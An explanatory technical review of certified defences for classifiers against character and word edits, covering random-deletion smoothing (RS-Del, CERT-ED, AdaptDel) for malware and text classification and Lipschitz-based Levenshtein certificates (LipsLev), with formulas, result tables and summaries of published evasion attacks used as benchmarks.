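| Attacker's edits to x | Radius before rounding down | Example |
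|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | log((1 − μ)/(1 − ν)) / log p | 780 |
| Insertions only | log(ν/μ) / log p | 136 |
| Insertions and deletions | log(ν/μ) / log p | 136 |
| Any set that includes substitutions | log(1 + ν − μ) / log p | 134 |

Deletions do little harm because RS-Del already deletes characters at random. If 780 characters are removed from a text, every copy of the shortened text can also arise from the original, and these copies make up p^780, or 2%, of the original's copies. If 1% of the original's copies are misclassified, at most half of the shortened text's copies can be.

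The table assumes that the system certifies the original text and the attacker edits it afterwards. A deployed system certifies the text it receives, which reverses the first two rows. If the attacker only inserted characters, the original is the received text with some characters deleted, so the larger radius of 780 applies. The table in *RS-Del* counts edits this way, from the received text back to the original. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses the same convention and defines the certified set as all texts that the attacker could have turned into the received one.

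The radius depends much more on p than on μ. In the example, perfect confidence would raise it only from 134 to 138, while deleting 99.9% of the characters instead of 99.5% would raise that limit to 692. Input length is not in the formula, but it determines how much deletion a classifier can tolerate. At p = 0.995, a file of 250,000 bytes keeps about 1,250 bytes, but 61% of the copies of a 100-character review would be empty.

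### Sampling, abstention and the chance of error

Since μ is too costly to calculate exactly, Huang and colleagues estimate it from samples:

1. They classify 1,000 randomly shortened copies and choose the class with the most votes, after subtracting any class-specific threshold.
2. They classify 4,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. From this count, they calculate a lower confidence bound on μ, with an error rate of α = 0.05.
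4. If the bound is below ν, the classifier abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and the radius, using the lower bound in place of μ.

The second step uses new copies because the first sample tends to overstate the share of the class chosen from it. If 2,040 of the 4,000 copies are assigned to the chosen class, its share is 51%, but the lower bound is only about 49.7%, so the classifier abstains.

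If the model gives all 4,000 copies the same prediction, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/4000), or 0.99925. With p = 0.995, the radius is 137, compared with a theoretical limit of 138. Reducing the error probability α from 0.05 to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.9983 but leaves the radius at 137.

Sampling causes a second kind of uncertainty that α does not cover. The certificate applies to the exact vote, but a deployed system also has to estimate the vote on the attacked text from random samples. Near the edge of the certified ball, the winning class may have barely more than half of the exact vote. A sample of 1,000 copies could then favour the other class, or the classifier could abstain, even though the certificate is valid.

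### Malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on Windows programs, which a detector labels malicious or benign. Attackers have a clear motive to edit malicious files, and many edits leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Rule-based scanners are sensitive to such edits. When the team applied a published set of YARA rules, which search files for known byte patterns, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

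The base classifier was MalConv, a convolutional network that reads a program as a sequence of raw bytes without running it. The team cut off files after two megabytes, trained MalConv on files shortened by random deletion, and set its decision threshold to give false alarms on about 0.5% of benign files. They used two datasets. Sleipnir2 combines malicious files from a public repository with benign ones from a single Windows installation with more than 300 software packages. VTFeed contains files that users submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with antivirus products. Its files are labeled malicious if at least 40 of the 68 products flagged them and benign if none did.

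| Deletion rate | Sleipnir2 clean accuracy (%) | VTFeed clean accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9 | 98.9 | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8 | – | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4 | 92.1 | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 86.9 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | – | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | – | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% for 128 edits of any kind. A file needs a lower confidence bound of at least 97.4% to reach that radius. Certifying a file took 5,000 runs of MalConv, whereas exhaustive checking would take more than 10³⁰⁸. The median radius was about 0.06% of the file's size, though some files had a radius as high as 9%.

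The small loss of accuracy on Sleipnir2 is surprising, since each copy contains only one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues suggest that the copies used in the vote together still cover nearly the entire file, even at a deletion rate of 99.9%. That is true at 99.5%, where 1,000 copies together contain about 99% of the bytes, but at 99.9% they contain only about 63%. The team also suggests that the task may be easy, because clues such as the file's size or the frequency of certain bytes survive deletion.

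The results on VTFeed support this caution. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points at a deletion rate of 97% and by 12 points at 99%, although the paper's text reports a loss of no more than 7 points. On Sleipnir2 the losses were 1.5 and 0.8 points. The benign and malicious files in Sleipnir2 come from different sources, while those in VTFeed come from the same source. A classifier may therefore be able to separate the Sleipnir2 classes by features that have little to do with malice.

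The team also compared RS-Del with randomized ablation, an earlier smoothing method that replaces random bytes with a blank symbol and certifies only substitutions. At equal rates of deletion and blanking, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificates cover more kinds of edit. RS-Del also trained about five times as fast per pass through the data, because deletion shortens the files.

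### Different thresholds for malicious and benign files

An attacker rarely wants a harmless program to look malicious, so certificates matter more for malicious files. Huang and colleagues therefore let the smoothed classifier flag a file even when fewer than half of its copies are classified as malicious. If the threshold is 5%, ν in the radius formula is 0.05 for malicious files and 0.95 for benign ones. To evade detection, an attacker then has to change the label of nearly all the copies of a malicious file.

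To keep false alarms at 0.5%, the team raised MalConv's own threshold for classifying a copy as malicious. The table gives the results on Sleipnir2 at a deletion rate of 99.5%.

| Share of votes needed to flag a file | Malicious files missed (%) | Median radius, malicious | Median radius, benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8 | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 582 | 1 |
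| 0.5% | 6.9 | 506 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold to 5% more than quadrupled the median radius for malicious files without causing the model to miss more malware. The radius shrank again at thresholds below 1%. At a threshold of 0.5%, the radius could theoretically reach 1,057 bytes, but only for files with nearly unanimous votes. The median radius of 506 bytes corresponds to a confidence of about 93%. MalConv's stricter standard for single copies probably lowered the confidence.

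### Edits to whole instructions

Many of the machine instructions in a program are several bytes long. Huang and colleagues divided each file into instructions and other pieces using a disassembler, a tool that recovers instructions from raw bytes. RS-Del then deleted whole pieces, and the certificates counted edits to pieces. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, clean accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was 137 pieces, almost the same as for bytes. Replacing a three-byte instruction counts as one edit instead of three, so the same radius can cover larger changes. But changing one byte can make the disassembler divide the following bytes differently, which counts as several edits.

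### Tests against published attacks

Certificates may understate a detector's resistance to real attacks, because the edit ball includes files that would not run or would no longer be harmful. The team therefore applied published attacks to malicious files that the detectors had recognized. With the deletion rate set to 97%, they tested 500 files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, and allowed each attack five attempts per file. To save time, they limited the smoothed detector's vote to 100 copies. "Full access" means that the attacker could inspect the model, and "queries" that the attacker saw only its scores. The last four columns give the percentage of files for which the attack succeeded.

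| Attack | Median edits | Sleipnir2, MalConv | Sleipnir2, RS-Del | VTFeed, MalConv | VTFeed, RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, full access: moves blocks of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8 | 56.7 | 94.1 | 74.5 |
| Slack, full access: overwrites unused bytes | 34.7 KB | 57.9 | 85.3 | 96.0 | 43.9 |
| Disp, queries | 17.2 KB | 0.8 | 0.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| HDOS, queries: changes an obsolete header | 58 bytes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
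| HField, queries: changes other header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GAMMA, queries: appends parts of benign files | 2.1 MB | 99.2 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 100.0 |

Smoothing helped in most cases but made Slack more successful on Sleipnir2 and GAMMA more successful on VTFeed. Neither result contradicts a certificate, because the largest possible radius at this deletion rate is 22 bytes and these two attacks typically change thousands or millions of bytes. The team suspects that the attacks add so much harmless-looking material that it outweighs the evidence that the file is malicious.

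Only HField typically edits 22 bytes or fewer. A deletion rate of 99.5% would also cover the typical HDOS attack, but neither attack was very successful against MalConv to begin with. The certificates therefore mostly rule out small attacks that nobody has found yet, and the strongest known attacks are far outside the certified radius.

The team designed attacks against plain MalConv and then tried them on RS-Del. GAMMA succeeded on nearly all files, while the other attacks succeeded on at most 2.9%.

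### Running time and the model behind the vote

Smoothing takes a lot of computing time. With a deletion rate of 95%, certifying the Sleipnir2 test set took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, while plain MalConv classified the whole set in five minutes. For VTFeed, certification took 500 hours and plain classification took four minutes. Huang and colleagues had not optimized their program, which spent most of its time producing the shortened copies. Even without a certificate, a prediction requires running the base classifier on 1,000 copies, which would take longer with a slower classifier.

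The certificates cover the vote, not MalConv on its own. The owner of an existing classifier usually also has to retrain it, because ordinary training does not prepare a model for inputs with most of their content missing. Without retraining, any certificates would still be valid, but the vote would often be wrong or too close to certify.

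## Random deletion applied to natural-language text, 2024–2025

Program files are long enough to classify even after random deletion has removed nearly all their bytes, but sentences can lose much less. With two classes and a confidence of 0.95 in the predicted class, the radius formula for random deletion requires a deletion rate of about 0.55 to certify one edit, 0.74 for two and 0.89 for five. A 100-character sentence would keep about 45, 26 or 11 characters at these rates. Even at the lowest rate, a five-letter word stays whole in fewer than 2% of copies. Certifying one edit requires deleting at least half of the text even if every copy gets the same label.

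CERT-ED (2024) and AdaptDel (2025), both from the team behind RS-Del, delete whole words instead of characters, which leaves the formula unchanged. At a deletion rate of 0.89, an 18-word sentence keeps two words on average. Those words are intact, though, and in a long article a few of them may be enough to identify the topic.

### Words as the unit, and more than two classes

CERT-ED splits a text at its spaces, deletes each word with probability p and passes the rest to the language model RoBERTa. Although RoBERTa splits the remaining words into subword tokens, the certificate counts word edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word. A certificate for two edits therefore covers any number of typos inside two words, while a typo that adds or removes a space can count as two edits. Huang and colleagues note that the method would also work on characters, but all the experiments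 with CERT-ED and AdaptDel use words.

RS-Del had only distinguished two classes. With more classes, the winner may have less than half of the vote, so CERT-ED compares it with the runner-up. In the worst case, r edits lower the winner's share by 1 − p^r and raise the runner-up's by the same amount. If μ₁ and μ₂ are their shares, the certified radius is

⌊log(1 − (μ₁ − μ₂)/2) / log p⌋.

Suppose a four-topic classifier gives the winner 48% of the vote and the runner-up 20%, and p = 0.9. One edit can close at most 20 points of the 28-point gap, but two could close 38, so the radius is 1. A rule that required a majority would certify nothing here. With two classes, the formula gives the same radius as before.

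### Accuracy and radius at different deletion rates

Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts with randomly deleted words. The sample sizes and the error rate were the same as for RS-Del. The table gives clean accuracy in percent, with the median certified radius in words in brackets. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable and satirical news.

| Dataset | Words per text | No smoothing | 80% deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted | 99% deleted |
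|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 (2) | 91.7 (3) | 87.8 (3) | 25.1 (0) |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5 | 89.6 (1) | 88.3 (2) | 85.6 (3) | 68.0 (6) |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 (3) | 97.8 (6) | 97.8 (10) | 84.2 (25) |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2 | 98.9 (3) | 98.3 (6) | 96.1 (10) | 86.9 (19) |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2 | 95.6 (2) | 93.2 (5) | 92.1 (8) | 85.8 (16) |

Random deletion can guarantee robustness to one edit with almost no loss of clean accuracy. At a deletion rate of 60%, the median radius was 1 on all five datasets, and clean accuracy was higher than without smoothing on every dataset except IMDB, where it was 0.3 points lower. At a 50% deletion rate, the median radius was 0 on all five datasets.

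The largest possible certified radius is 3 at a deletion rate of 80%, 6 at 90% and 13 at 95%. The median text in SpamAssassin and LUN reaches the limit at 80% and 90%. IMDB texts are about as long but have much smaller radii, probably because a single word such as "not" can decide whether a review is positive.

AG-News articles are so short that at 95% deletion they keep only about two words, and the median radius is no larger than at 90%. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies are empty, and accuracy falls to the level of guessing among four topics. Longer articles also have larger certificates. At 90%, the median certificate covers two edits for the shortest quarter of the articles, which average 27 words, and four for the longest quarter, which average 51.

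### RanMASK and the size of the certified set

The main baseline in these experiments was RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2023. It applies randomized ablation to words, replacing some at random with a mask symbol. Its certified radius is a Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so it certifies only word substitutions and does not cover even a single inserted word.

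A radius of 2 covers more texts for CERT-ED than for RanMASK, because CERT-ED's certified set also includes texts with insertions and deletions. To compare the two, Huang and colleagues count the texts in each certified set and call the result certified cardinality. They assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the number of tokens RoBERTa uses. The count is exact for RanMASK but only a lower bound for CERT-ED, typically about a tenth of the true number.

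On AG-News, CERT-ED and RanMASK both have a median radius of 2 when 80% of the words are deleted or masked. The median certified set has at least 10^12.65 texts for CERT-ED and 10^12.25 for RanMASK, a ratio of about 2.5. On SatNews at 95%, the ratio is nearly 50 million, but CERT-ED's median radius is only one edit larger, 8 instead of 7.

One more edit can greatly increase the number of possible texts because the attacker chooses both a position and a new word. In a text of 100 words, one substitution can produce about 5 million different texts and two can produce 12.5 trillion, or 2.5 million times as many. For the datasets with longer texts, each additional edit of any kind usually adds six or seven orders of magnitude to this number.

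The size also depends on the assumed vocabulary. Attackers can use more than 50,265 words, since every misspelling is a new word. If they could choose from a billion strings, each substitution or insertion would add another 4.3 orders of magnitude to the size without making the certificates any stronger. Set size is useful for comparing certificates of different shapes, but the radius better measures how much an attacker has to change.

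At the deletion rates that Huang and colleagues highlight, CERT-ED had higher clean accuracy and larger certified sets than RanMASK on every dataset except AG-News. There, RanMASK with 90% masking had 92.4% clean accuracy and a median radius of four substitutions, compared with 91.7% and three edits for CERT-ED. The team argues that masks preserve the positions of the remaining words, which helps with short texts, but a long text full of masks may confuse the model. On IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50% when it masked 95% of the words. CERT-ED was also faster, certifying an IMDB review in 3.3 seconds, compared with 13.3 for RanMASK.

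Huang and colleagues left out Text-CRS, another 2024 method that covers insertions and deletions. It limits the total distance that words may move to at most n places for a text of n words. It represents a deletion by moving the word to the end, which shifts all the later words forward by one place. Deleting the first of 100 words therefore causes a total movement of 198 places, when the limit is at most 100. Converted into edit distance, its certificates for insertions and deletions have a radius of 0 for any text longer than two words.

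### Direct and transferred attacks

The team also attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, reducing the vote to 100 copies to save time. The table gives attack accuracy in percent for two of the five attacks, with 90% of the words deleted or masked. DeepWordBug misspells important words, and Clare can replace and insert words.

| Dataset | DeepWordBug, RoBERTa | DeepWordBug, RanMASK | DeepWordBug, CERT-ED | Clare, RoBERTa | Clare, RanMASK | Clare, CERT-ED |
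|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 43.5 | 47.7 | 56.9 | 29.5 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| IMDB | 30.0 | 45.9 | 49.9 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 82.3 |
| SpamAssassin | 80.2 | 92.1 | 94.3 | 92.1 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| LUN | 78.5 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| SatNews | 61.4 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on every dataset against DeepWordBug and against two attacks that replace words. Results were mixed against Clare and against BAE-I, an attack that inserts words, even though RanMASK has no certificate for insertions. The time limit of ten minutes per text partly explains this. CERT-ED runs faster, so on AG-News Clare could send it 8,891 queries on average, compared with 4,253 for RanMASK. On SatNews, Clare ran out of time on every text against both defences, so its results there don't measure their robustness.

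The Clare attack caused the undefended model to miss one spam email by inserting two words, but CERT-ED had certified its prediction for that email against up to three edits.

In a second test, the team ran the smoothed models on altered texts that the undefended RoBERTa had misclassified. CERT-ED correctly classified between 77% and 93% of the texts that DeepWordBug had misspelled, depending on the dataset. Across all five attacks and five datasets, it was more accurate than RanMASK in 18 of 25 comparisons. In direct attacks, it was more accurate in 19 of 25, according to the published table (the paper's text gives 20).

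### AdaptDel: a rate that depends on length

Using the same deletion rate for every text is a compromise between short and long texts. At 90%, a 50-word email keeps five words, which may be too few, while a 460-word email keeps 46, perhaps more than a spam filter needs. Deleting 95% of the long email's words would still leave 23 and would raise its largest possible certified radius from 6 to about 13.

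AdaptDel deletes each word of an n-word text with probability

max(p₀, 1 − k/n),

where p₀ is a minimum rate and k is 1 − p₀ times the average text length, rounded down. For IMDB, with p₀ = 0.9 and an average of 231 words, k is 23. Texts of up to 230 words lose 90% of their words, as in CERT-ED, and longer ones keep 23 on average, whatever their length. Without the minimum, a 40-word text would lose only 42.5% of its words, too few to certify even one edit. AdaptDel thus helps long texts but leaves short ones with the same problem as before.

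A variant called AdaptDel+ groups texts by length and chooses k separately for each group. It searches for the k that gives the largest radius at which a required share of training texts, usually 75%, is both correctly classified and certified. The search took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

### A proof for two different rates

The proof for RS-Del compares the shortened copies that two neighbouring texts have in common. If both texts use the same deletion rate, each copy's probabilities under the two texts differ by a factor that does not depend on how many words the copy keeps. Under AdaptDel, an insertion or deletion can change the deletion rate because it changes the text's length, and the factor then depends on the number of words kept.

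For example, suppose the deletion rate is 0.5 for "good film" and 0.6 for "good long film". The table gives the probability of each copy that "good film" can produce.

| Copy | From "good film" | From "good long film" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| good film | 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.384 |
| good | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.576 |
| film | 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.576 |
| empty | 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.864 |

If both texts had a rate of 0.5, every ratio would be 0.5. Suppose the predicted class has a confidence of 0.75 at "good film", so the classifier assigns three of the four copies to it. In the worst case, these are the three with the lowest ratios. The confidence at "good long film" is then at least the sum of their probabilities under that text, which is 0.384.

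Finding the worst case for longer texts is a knapsack problem. The task is to choose deletion patterns whose total probability under the original text reaches a required level, while keeping their total probability under the altered text as low as possible. Huang and colleagues solve it by taking the patterns in order of how many words they keep, since the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on that number. The bound can be loose because it ignores that two patterns that leave the same words must receive the same label.

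Because the deletion rate depends only on the text's length, the bound is the same for all altered texts with the same numbers of insertions, deletions and substitutions. For ten edits, the method checks 66 combinations instead of more than 10⁶⁰ texts. The proof also allows the rate to depend on the words, but the method would then have to calculate a separate bound for every text in the edit ball.

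### Thirty orders of magnitude, or about five edits

The table compares the methods at a deletion rate of 90%, the minimum for AdaptDel in this test. AdaptDel+ sets its own rates. Clean accuracy is in percent, and the radii are mean values measured in words. The Yelp reviews average 134 words and have five possible ratings. RoBERTa without smoothing classifies 69.3% of them correctly.

| Dataset | CERT-ED, clean | CERT-ED, radius | AdaptDel, clean | AdaptDel, radius | AdaptDel+, clean | AdaptDel+, radius |
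|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6 | 0.75 | 57.0 | 0.99 | 56.2 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 2.35 | 88.0 | 2.86 | 88.1 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8 | 5.03 | 97.7 | 6.25 | 96.9 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2 | 4.94 | 97.9 | 5.65 | 95.1 | 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report that the median certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, but gains of that size occurred only with AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN. The median set grew from 10^38.7 to 10^72.7 texts on SpamAssassin and from 10^37.7 to 10^66.9 on LUN. Each edit accounts for six or seven orders of magnitude, so these gains amount to about five more edits in texts that average well over 200 words. On IMDB, the median set was slightly smaller under AdaptDel+ than under CERT-ED.

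Much of the gain comes from deleting more words, which CERT-ED can also do. In the earlier experiments, CERT-ED at a 95% deletion rate reached 10^67.0 texts on SpamAssassin and 10^61.4 on LUN. AdaptDel+ exceeds these figures by less than six orders of magnitude, or about one edit, and its clean accuracy is about one point lower on both datasets. AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% reached 10^69.8 and 10^65.7, with almost the same clean accuracy as CERT-ED at 95%. Adapting the rate to length therefore helps, but by much less than the headline figure.

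AdaptDel's larger radii did not make it clearly more resistant to known attacks. In tests on 200 texts per dataset, AdaptDel and CERT-ED both had 54.0% accuracy on IMDB and 94.5% on SpamAssassin under the DeepWordBug attack. On LUN, the same attack left AdaptDel with 92.0% and CERT-ED with 96.0%. FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, resisted BAE-I better than either on IMDB, with 73.0% accuracy compared with 66.0% for AdaptDel and 69.0% for CERT-ED. But BERT-Attack, which replaces words, reduced FreeLB's accuracy on IMDB to 6.0%, while AdaptDel's was 57.5%.

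### Follow-up work in 2026

*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies RS-Del to finding the parts of a neural network responsible for a particular behaviour. It randomly deletes elements of the data used in the search and certifies which parts would stay included or stay excluded after a limited number of edits to that data.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the bounds from CERT-ED to build a less computationally demanding substitute for a certificate against a given number of insertions. The substitute's guarantee is marginal, meaning it limits the error rate across inputs as a whole, not for each one.

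*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) handles changes in length by padding every prompt to the same length with a special token, rather than by random deletion. An attacker who appends five tokens therefore replaces five padding tokens, and the certificate depends on the number of appended tokens, not on the length of the prompt. This works well for additions at the end, but inserting one token at the start of a 100-token prompt shifts all the others and can count as 101 substitutions.

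## Deterministic Levenshtein certificates from Lipschitz bounds, 2025

Certifying one text with random deletion takes thousands of runs of the classifier, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, needs only one run and no sampling. It uses an upper bound on how much one edit can change the classifier's scores.

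### From a margin to a number of edits

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than Ld. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the condition to an 1864 paper on Fourier series by the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. The tutorial covers a decade of work on networks with known Lipschitz constants, which can certify a prediction with one forward pass. Most of this work deals with inputs such as images, where distance is measured between lists of numbers of equal length.

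For text, let g be the margin between two classes, that is, the predicted class's score minus the other's. Suppose one edit can never change this margin by more than G. A text at Levenshtein distance d is d single edits away, so its margin differs by at most dG. The predicted class therefore stays ahead as long as g > dG, which gives a certified radius of

⌊g/G⌋.

If g/G is a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie, so the radius is g/G − 1. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest one over all rival classes.

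Computing g takes one run of the network. The hard part is finding a G that is valid for every text and every edit, and small enough to be useful.

### The ERP distance

Inside a network, a text is a sequence of vectors, and an insertion or deletion changes the length of the sequence. LipsLev compares these sequences with the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty), which Chen and Ng (2004) introduced for time series in *On The Marriage of Lp-norms and Edit Distance*. ERP works like the Levenshtein distance, except that the amount each edit adds to the distance depends on the vectors involved.

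Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i vectors of a sequence a and the first j vectors of a sequence b, and let ‖v‖ be the length of a vector v. Then D(0, 0) = 0, and

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + ‖aᵢ‖, D(i, j−1) + ‖bⱼ‖, D(i−1, j−1) + ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖ },

leaving out any option that would need a vector from an empty sequence. The three options are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. Deleting or inserting a vector costs as much as replacing it with zero or replacing zero with it.

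Suppose a network represents "c" by 2, "a" by 1 and "t" by 5. Then "ct" is (2, 5) and "cat" is (2, 1, 5). If we add a zero to the end of the shorter sequence and compare position by position, the distance is 0 + 4 + 5 = 9, because the insertion has shifted the "t". The ERP distance instead puts the zero in the gap, comparing (2, 0, 5) with (2, 1, 5), and gives 1, the size of the inserted number.

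If each character is represented by a vector with a single 1 in its own position, and the length of a vector is its largest entry, then every edit counts as 1, so the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance.

Chen and Ng chose zero as the constant for gaps partly because adding zeros to a sequence leaves its sum unchanged. The sums of two sequences therefore cannot differ by more than their ERP distance, which is convenient for a network that adds up its vectors.

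The ERP distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so going through an intermediate sequence never gives a smaller total than the direct distance, and bounds for single edits can be added up. For example, the distance from (0) to (1, 2) is 3, the distance from (1, 2) to (2, 3, 3) is 5, and the direct distance from (0) to (2, 3, 3) is 8. Dynamic time warping, an older measure that fills gaps by repeating the previous number, gives 3, 3 and 8 for the same pairs, which violates the inequality because 3 + 3 is less than 8.

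### The bound for each layer

The main experiments use small convolutional classifiers that apply learned patterns to every short window of text, like those in the 2019 interval experiments. The pooling step sums the results instead of averaging them. LipsLev calculates how much the embedding, the convolution and the output weights can each amplify an edit's effect, and multiplies the three factors.

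Replacing a character whose embedding is e with one whose embedding is e′ moves the embedded sequence by at most ‖e − e′‖ in ERP distance, and inserting or deleting a character whose embedding is e moves it by at most ‖e‖. M(E) is the largest of these bounds over the whole alphabet.

**Convolution and pooling.** A window of k characters multiplies its vectors by weight matrices K₁, …, K_k, adds the results and applies ReLU. Write ‖Kⱼ‖ for the most by which Kⱼ can stretch a vector. A substituted character occupies each place in the window at most once, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. The pooled total therefore changes by at most

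(‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_k‖) × M(E).

Insertions take more care because they also change which characters share a window. With windows of two, inserting v between x and y replaces the window xy with the windows xv and vy. Consider one unit of the convolution:

- If both new windows have a positive output, their sum exceeds the old output by at most (K₁ + K₂)v.
- If only one has a positive output, the total rises by no more than that output.
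- The total can never fall by more than the old output.

In all three cases, the change stays within the limit for substitutions, and a deletion is the same change in reverse. Wider windows can need a larger factor, since an insertion splits every window that spans the insertion point. Let M(K) be a factor that covers all three kinds of edit.

**Output weights.** The margin between two classes depends on the difference between their output weights. Let M(W) be the most by which any such difference can multiply a change in the pooled totals. Then

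G = M(E) × M(K) × M(W).

The size of each factor depends on the norm used to measure the length of a vector. The experiments use three norms, p = 1 (the sum of the entries' absolute values), p = 2 (Euclidean length) and p = ∞ (the largest absolute value).

### A network that counts letters

A small example network takes texts made up of "a" and "b". It uses windows of two characters, adds a zero at each end of the text, and measures vectors by their largest entry.

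| Stage | Weights | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | "a" is ½ and "b" is −½ | M(E) = 1 |
| Convolution | unit 1 adds the two numbers in a window; unit 2 adds them and reverses the sign | M(K) = 2 |
| Output | the score for class A is the total of unit 1; the score for class B is the total of unit 2 | M(W) = 2 |

For "aab", the sums in the four windows are ½, 1, 0 and −½. After ReLU, unit 1 totals 1.5 and unit 2 totals 0.5, so class A wins by 1. The margin always equals the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s, so this network classifies by majority vote.

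Here G = 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. A text with twelve "a"s and two "b"s has a margin of 10, and 10/4 = 2.5, so the certified radius is 2. In fact, no four edits can change the prediction, because each edit changes the margin by at most 2. G is twice that because M(W) allows for the worst change in both units at once, which no single edit can cause.

Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the constants of separate layers usually gives an overly pessimistic result. LipsLev partly corrects for this by calculating a local G that depends on the text and the two classes compared.

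### Why training includes the normalization

Rescaling a network's weights after training does not increase its certified radius. For example, dividing the toy network's convolution weights and output weights by 2 lowers G to 1, but it also lowers the margin from 10 to 2.5, so the certified radius is still 2.

LipsLev divides each layer's weights by that layer's factor throughout training, which keeps G at or below 1. An ordinary network can reduce its loss by enlarging its weights, which raises the margins and G together. With G bounded, the network can widen its margins only by separating the classes better. After training, the division can be done once, leaving an ordinary convolutional network.

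The alternative is to add a penalty on G to the training loss. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 SST-2 texts held out from training. The table gives their results for p = ∞, with certified accuracy at distance 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 0.0 | 2,850 |
| Penalty of 0.001 | 80.8 | 0.0 | 65 |
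| Penalty of 0.01 | 60.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 56.2 | 55.7 | about 0 |
| Normalized layers | 62.8 | 7.3 | 1 |

The ordinary model would need a margin above 2,850 to certify one edit. The heaviest penalty produced the nearly constant classifier described earlier. With the other two norms, normalized models reached 65.6% and 66.6% clean accuracy and certified 10.7% and 7.2%, respectively. Normalization avoids the search for a suitable penalty, but here it lowers clean accuracy by more than 20 points. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score 55.7%, only 7 to 11 points below the normalized models.

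### Results on four datasets

The main experiments covered AG-News, SST-2, IMDB and Fake-News, a collection of reliable and unreliable news articles. The networks had a single convolutional layer, set up as in the interval experiments. The team converted all text to lower case and averaged the results over three training runs. They used the first 1,000 test texts of each dataset except Fake-News, where they used only 50 because the slower methods took so long.

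The paper applies three methods to the same trained networks: exhaustive checking, interval bounds adapted to insertions and deletions, and LipsLev. At distance 2, exhaustive checking ran out of time and the interval method does not apply, so LipsLev can be compared only with accuracy against the Charmer attack. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | p | Clean | Exhaustive, distance 1 | Intervals, distance 1 | LipsLev, distance 1 | Charmer, distance 2 | LipsLev, distance 2 |
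|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | ∞ | 65.23 | 47.87 | 27.77 | 32.33 | 32.97 | 11.60 |
| AG-News | 1 | 69.63 | 54.43 | 18.93 | 34.50 | 37.77 | 12.53 |
| AG-News | 2 | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | ∞ | 63.95 | 39.68 | 33.94 | 14.68 | 19.92 | 0.99 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 | 30.70 | 0.73 |
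| IMDB | ∞ | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| IMDB | 1 | 69.57 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 52.20 | 6.80 |
| IMDB | 2 | 60.60 | 46.73 | 37.57 | 8.67 | 35.10 | 0.87 |
| Fake-News | ∞ | 100.00 | 86.67 | 85.33 | 85.33 | 76.00 | 68.67 |
| Fake-News | 1 | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| Fake-News | 2 | 98.00 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 87.33 | 78.00 | 71.33 |

At distance 1, LipsLev certified more texts than interval bounds did on AG-News and the same number on Fake-News. Interval bounds certified more on SST-2 and IMDB with all three norms, by 18 to 30 points on IMDB. None of the networks had been trained against interval bounds, so the bounds might do better on networks that were.

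The exhaustive results show how many robust texts each method misses. LipsLev certified about two thirds of the robust accuracy on AG-News, less than half on SST-2 and IMDB, and nearly all on Fake-News. Many of the low percentages on SST-2 and IMDB thus come from a loose bound rather than a fragile classifier.

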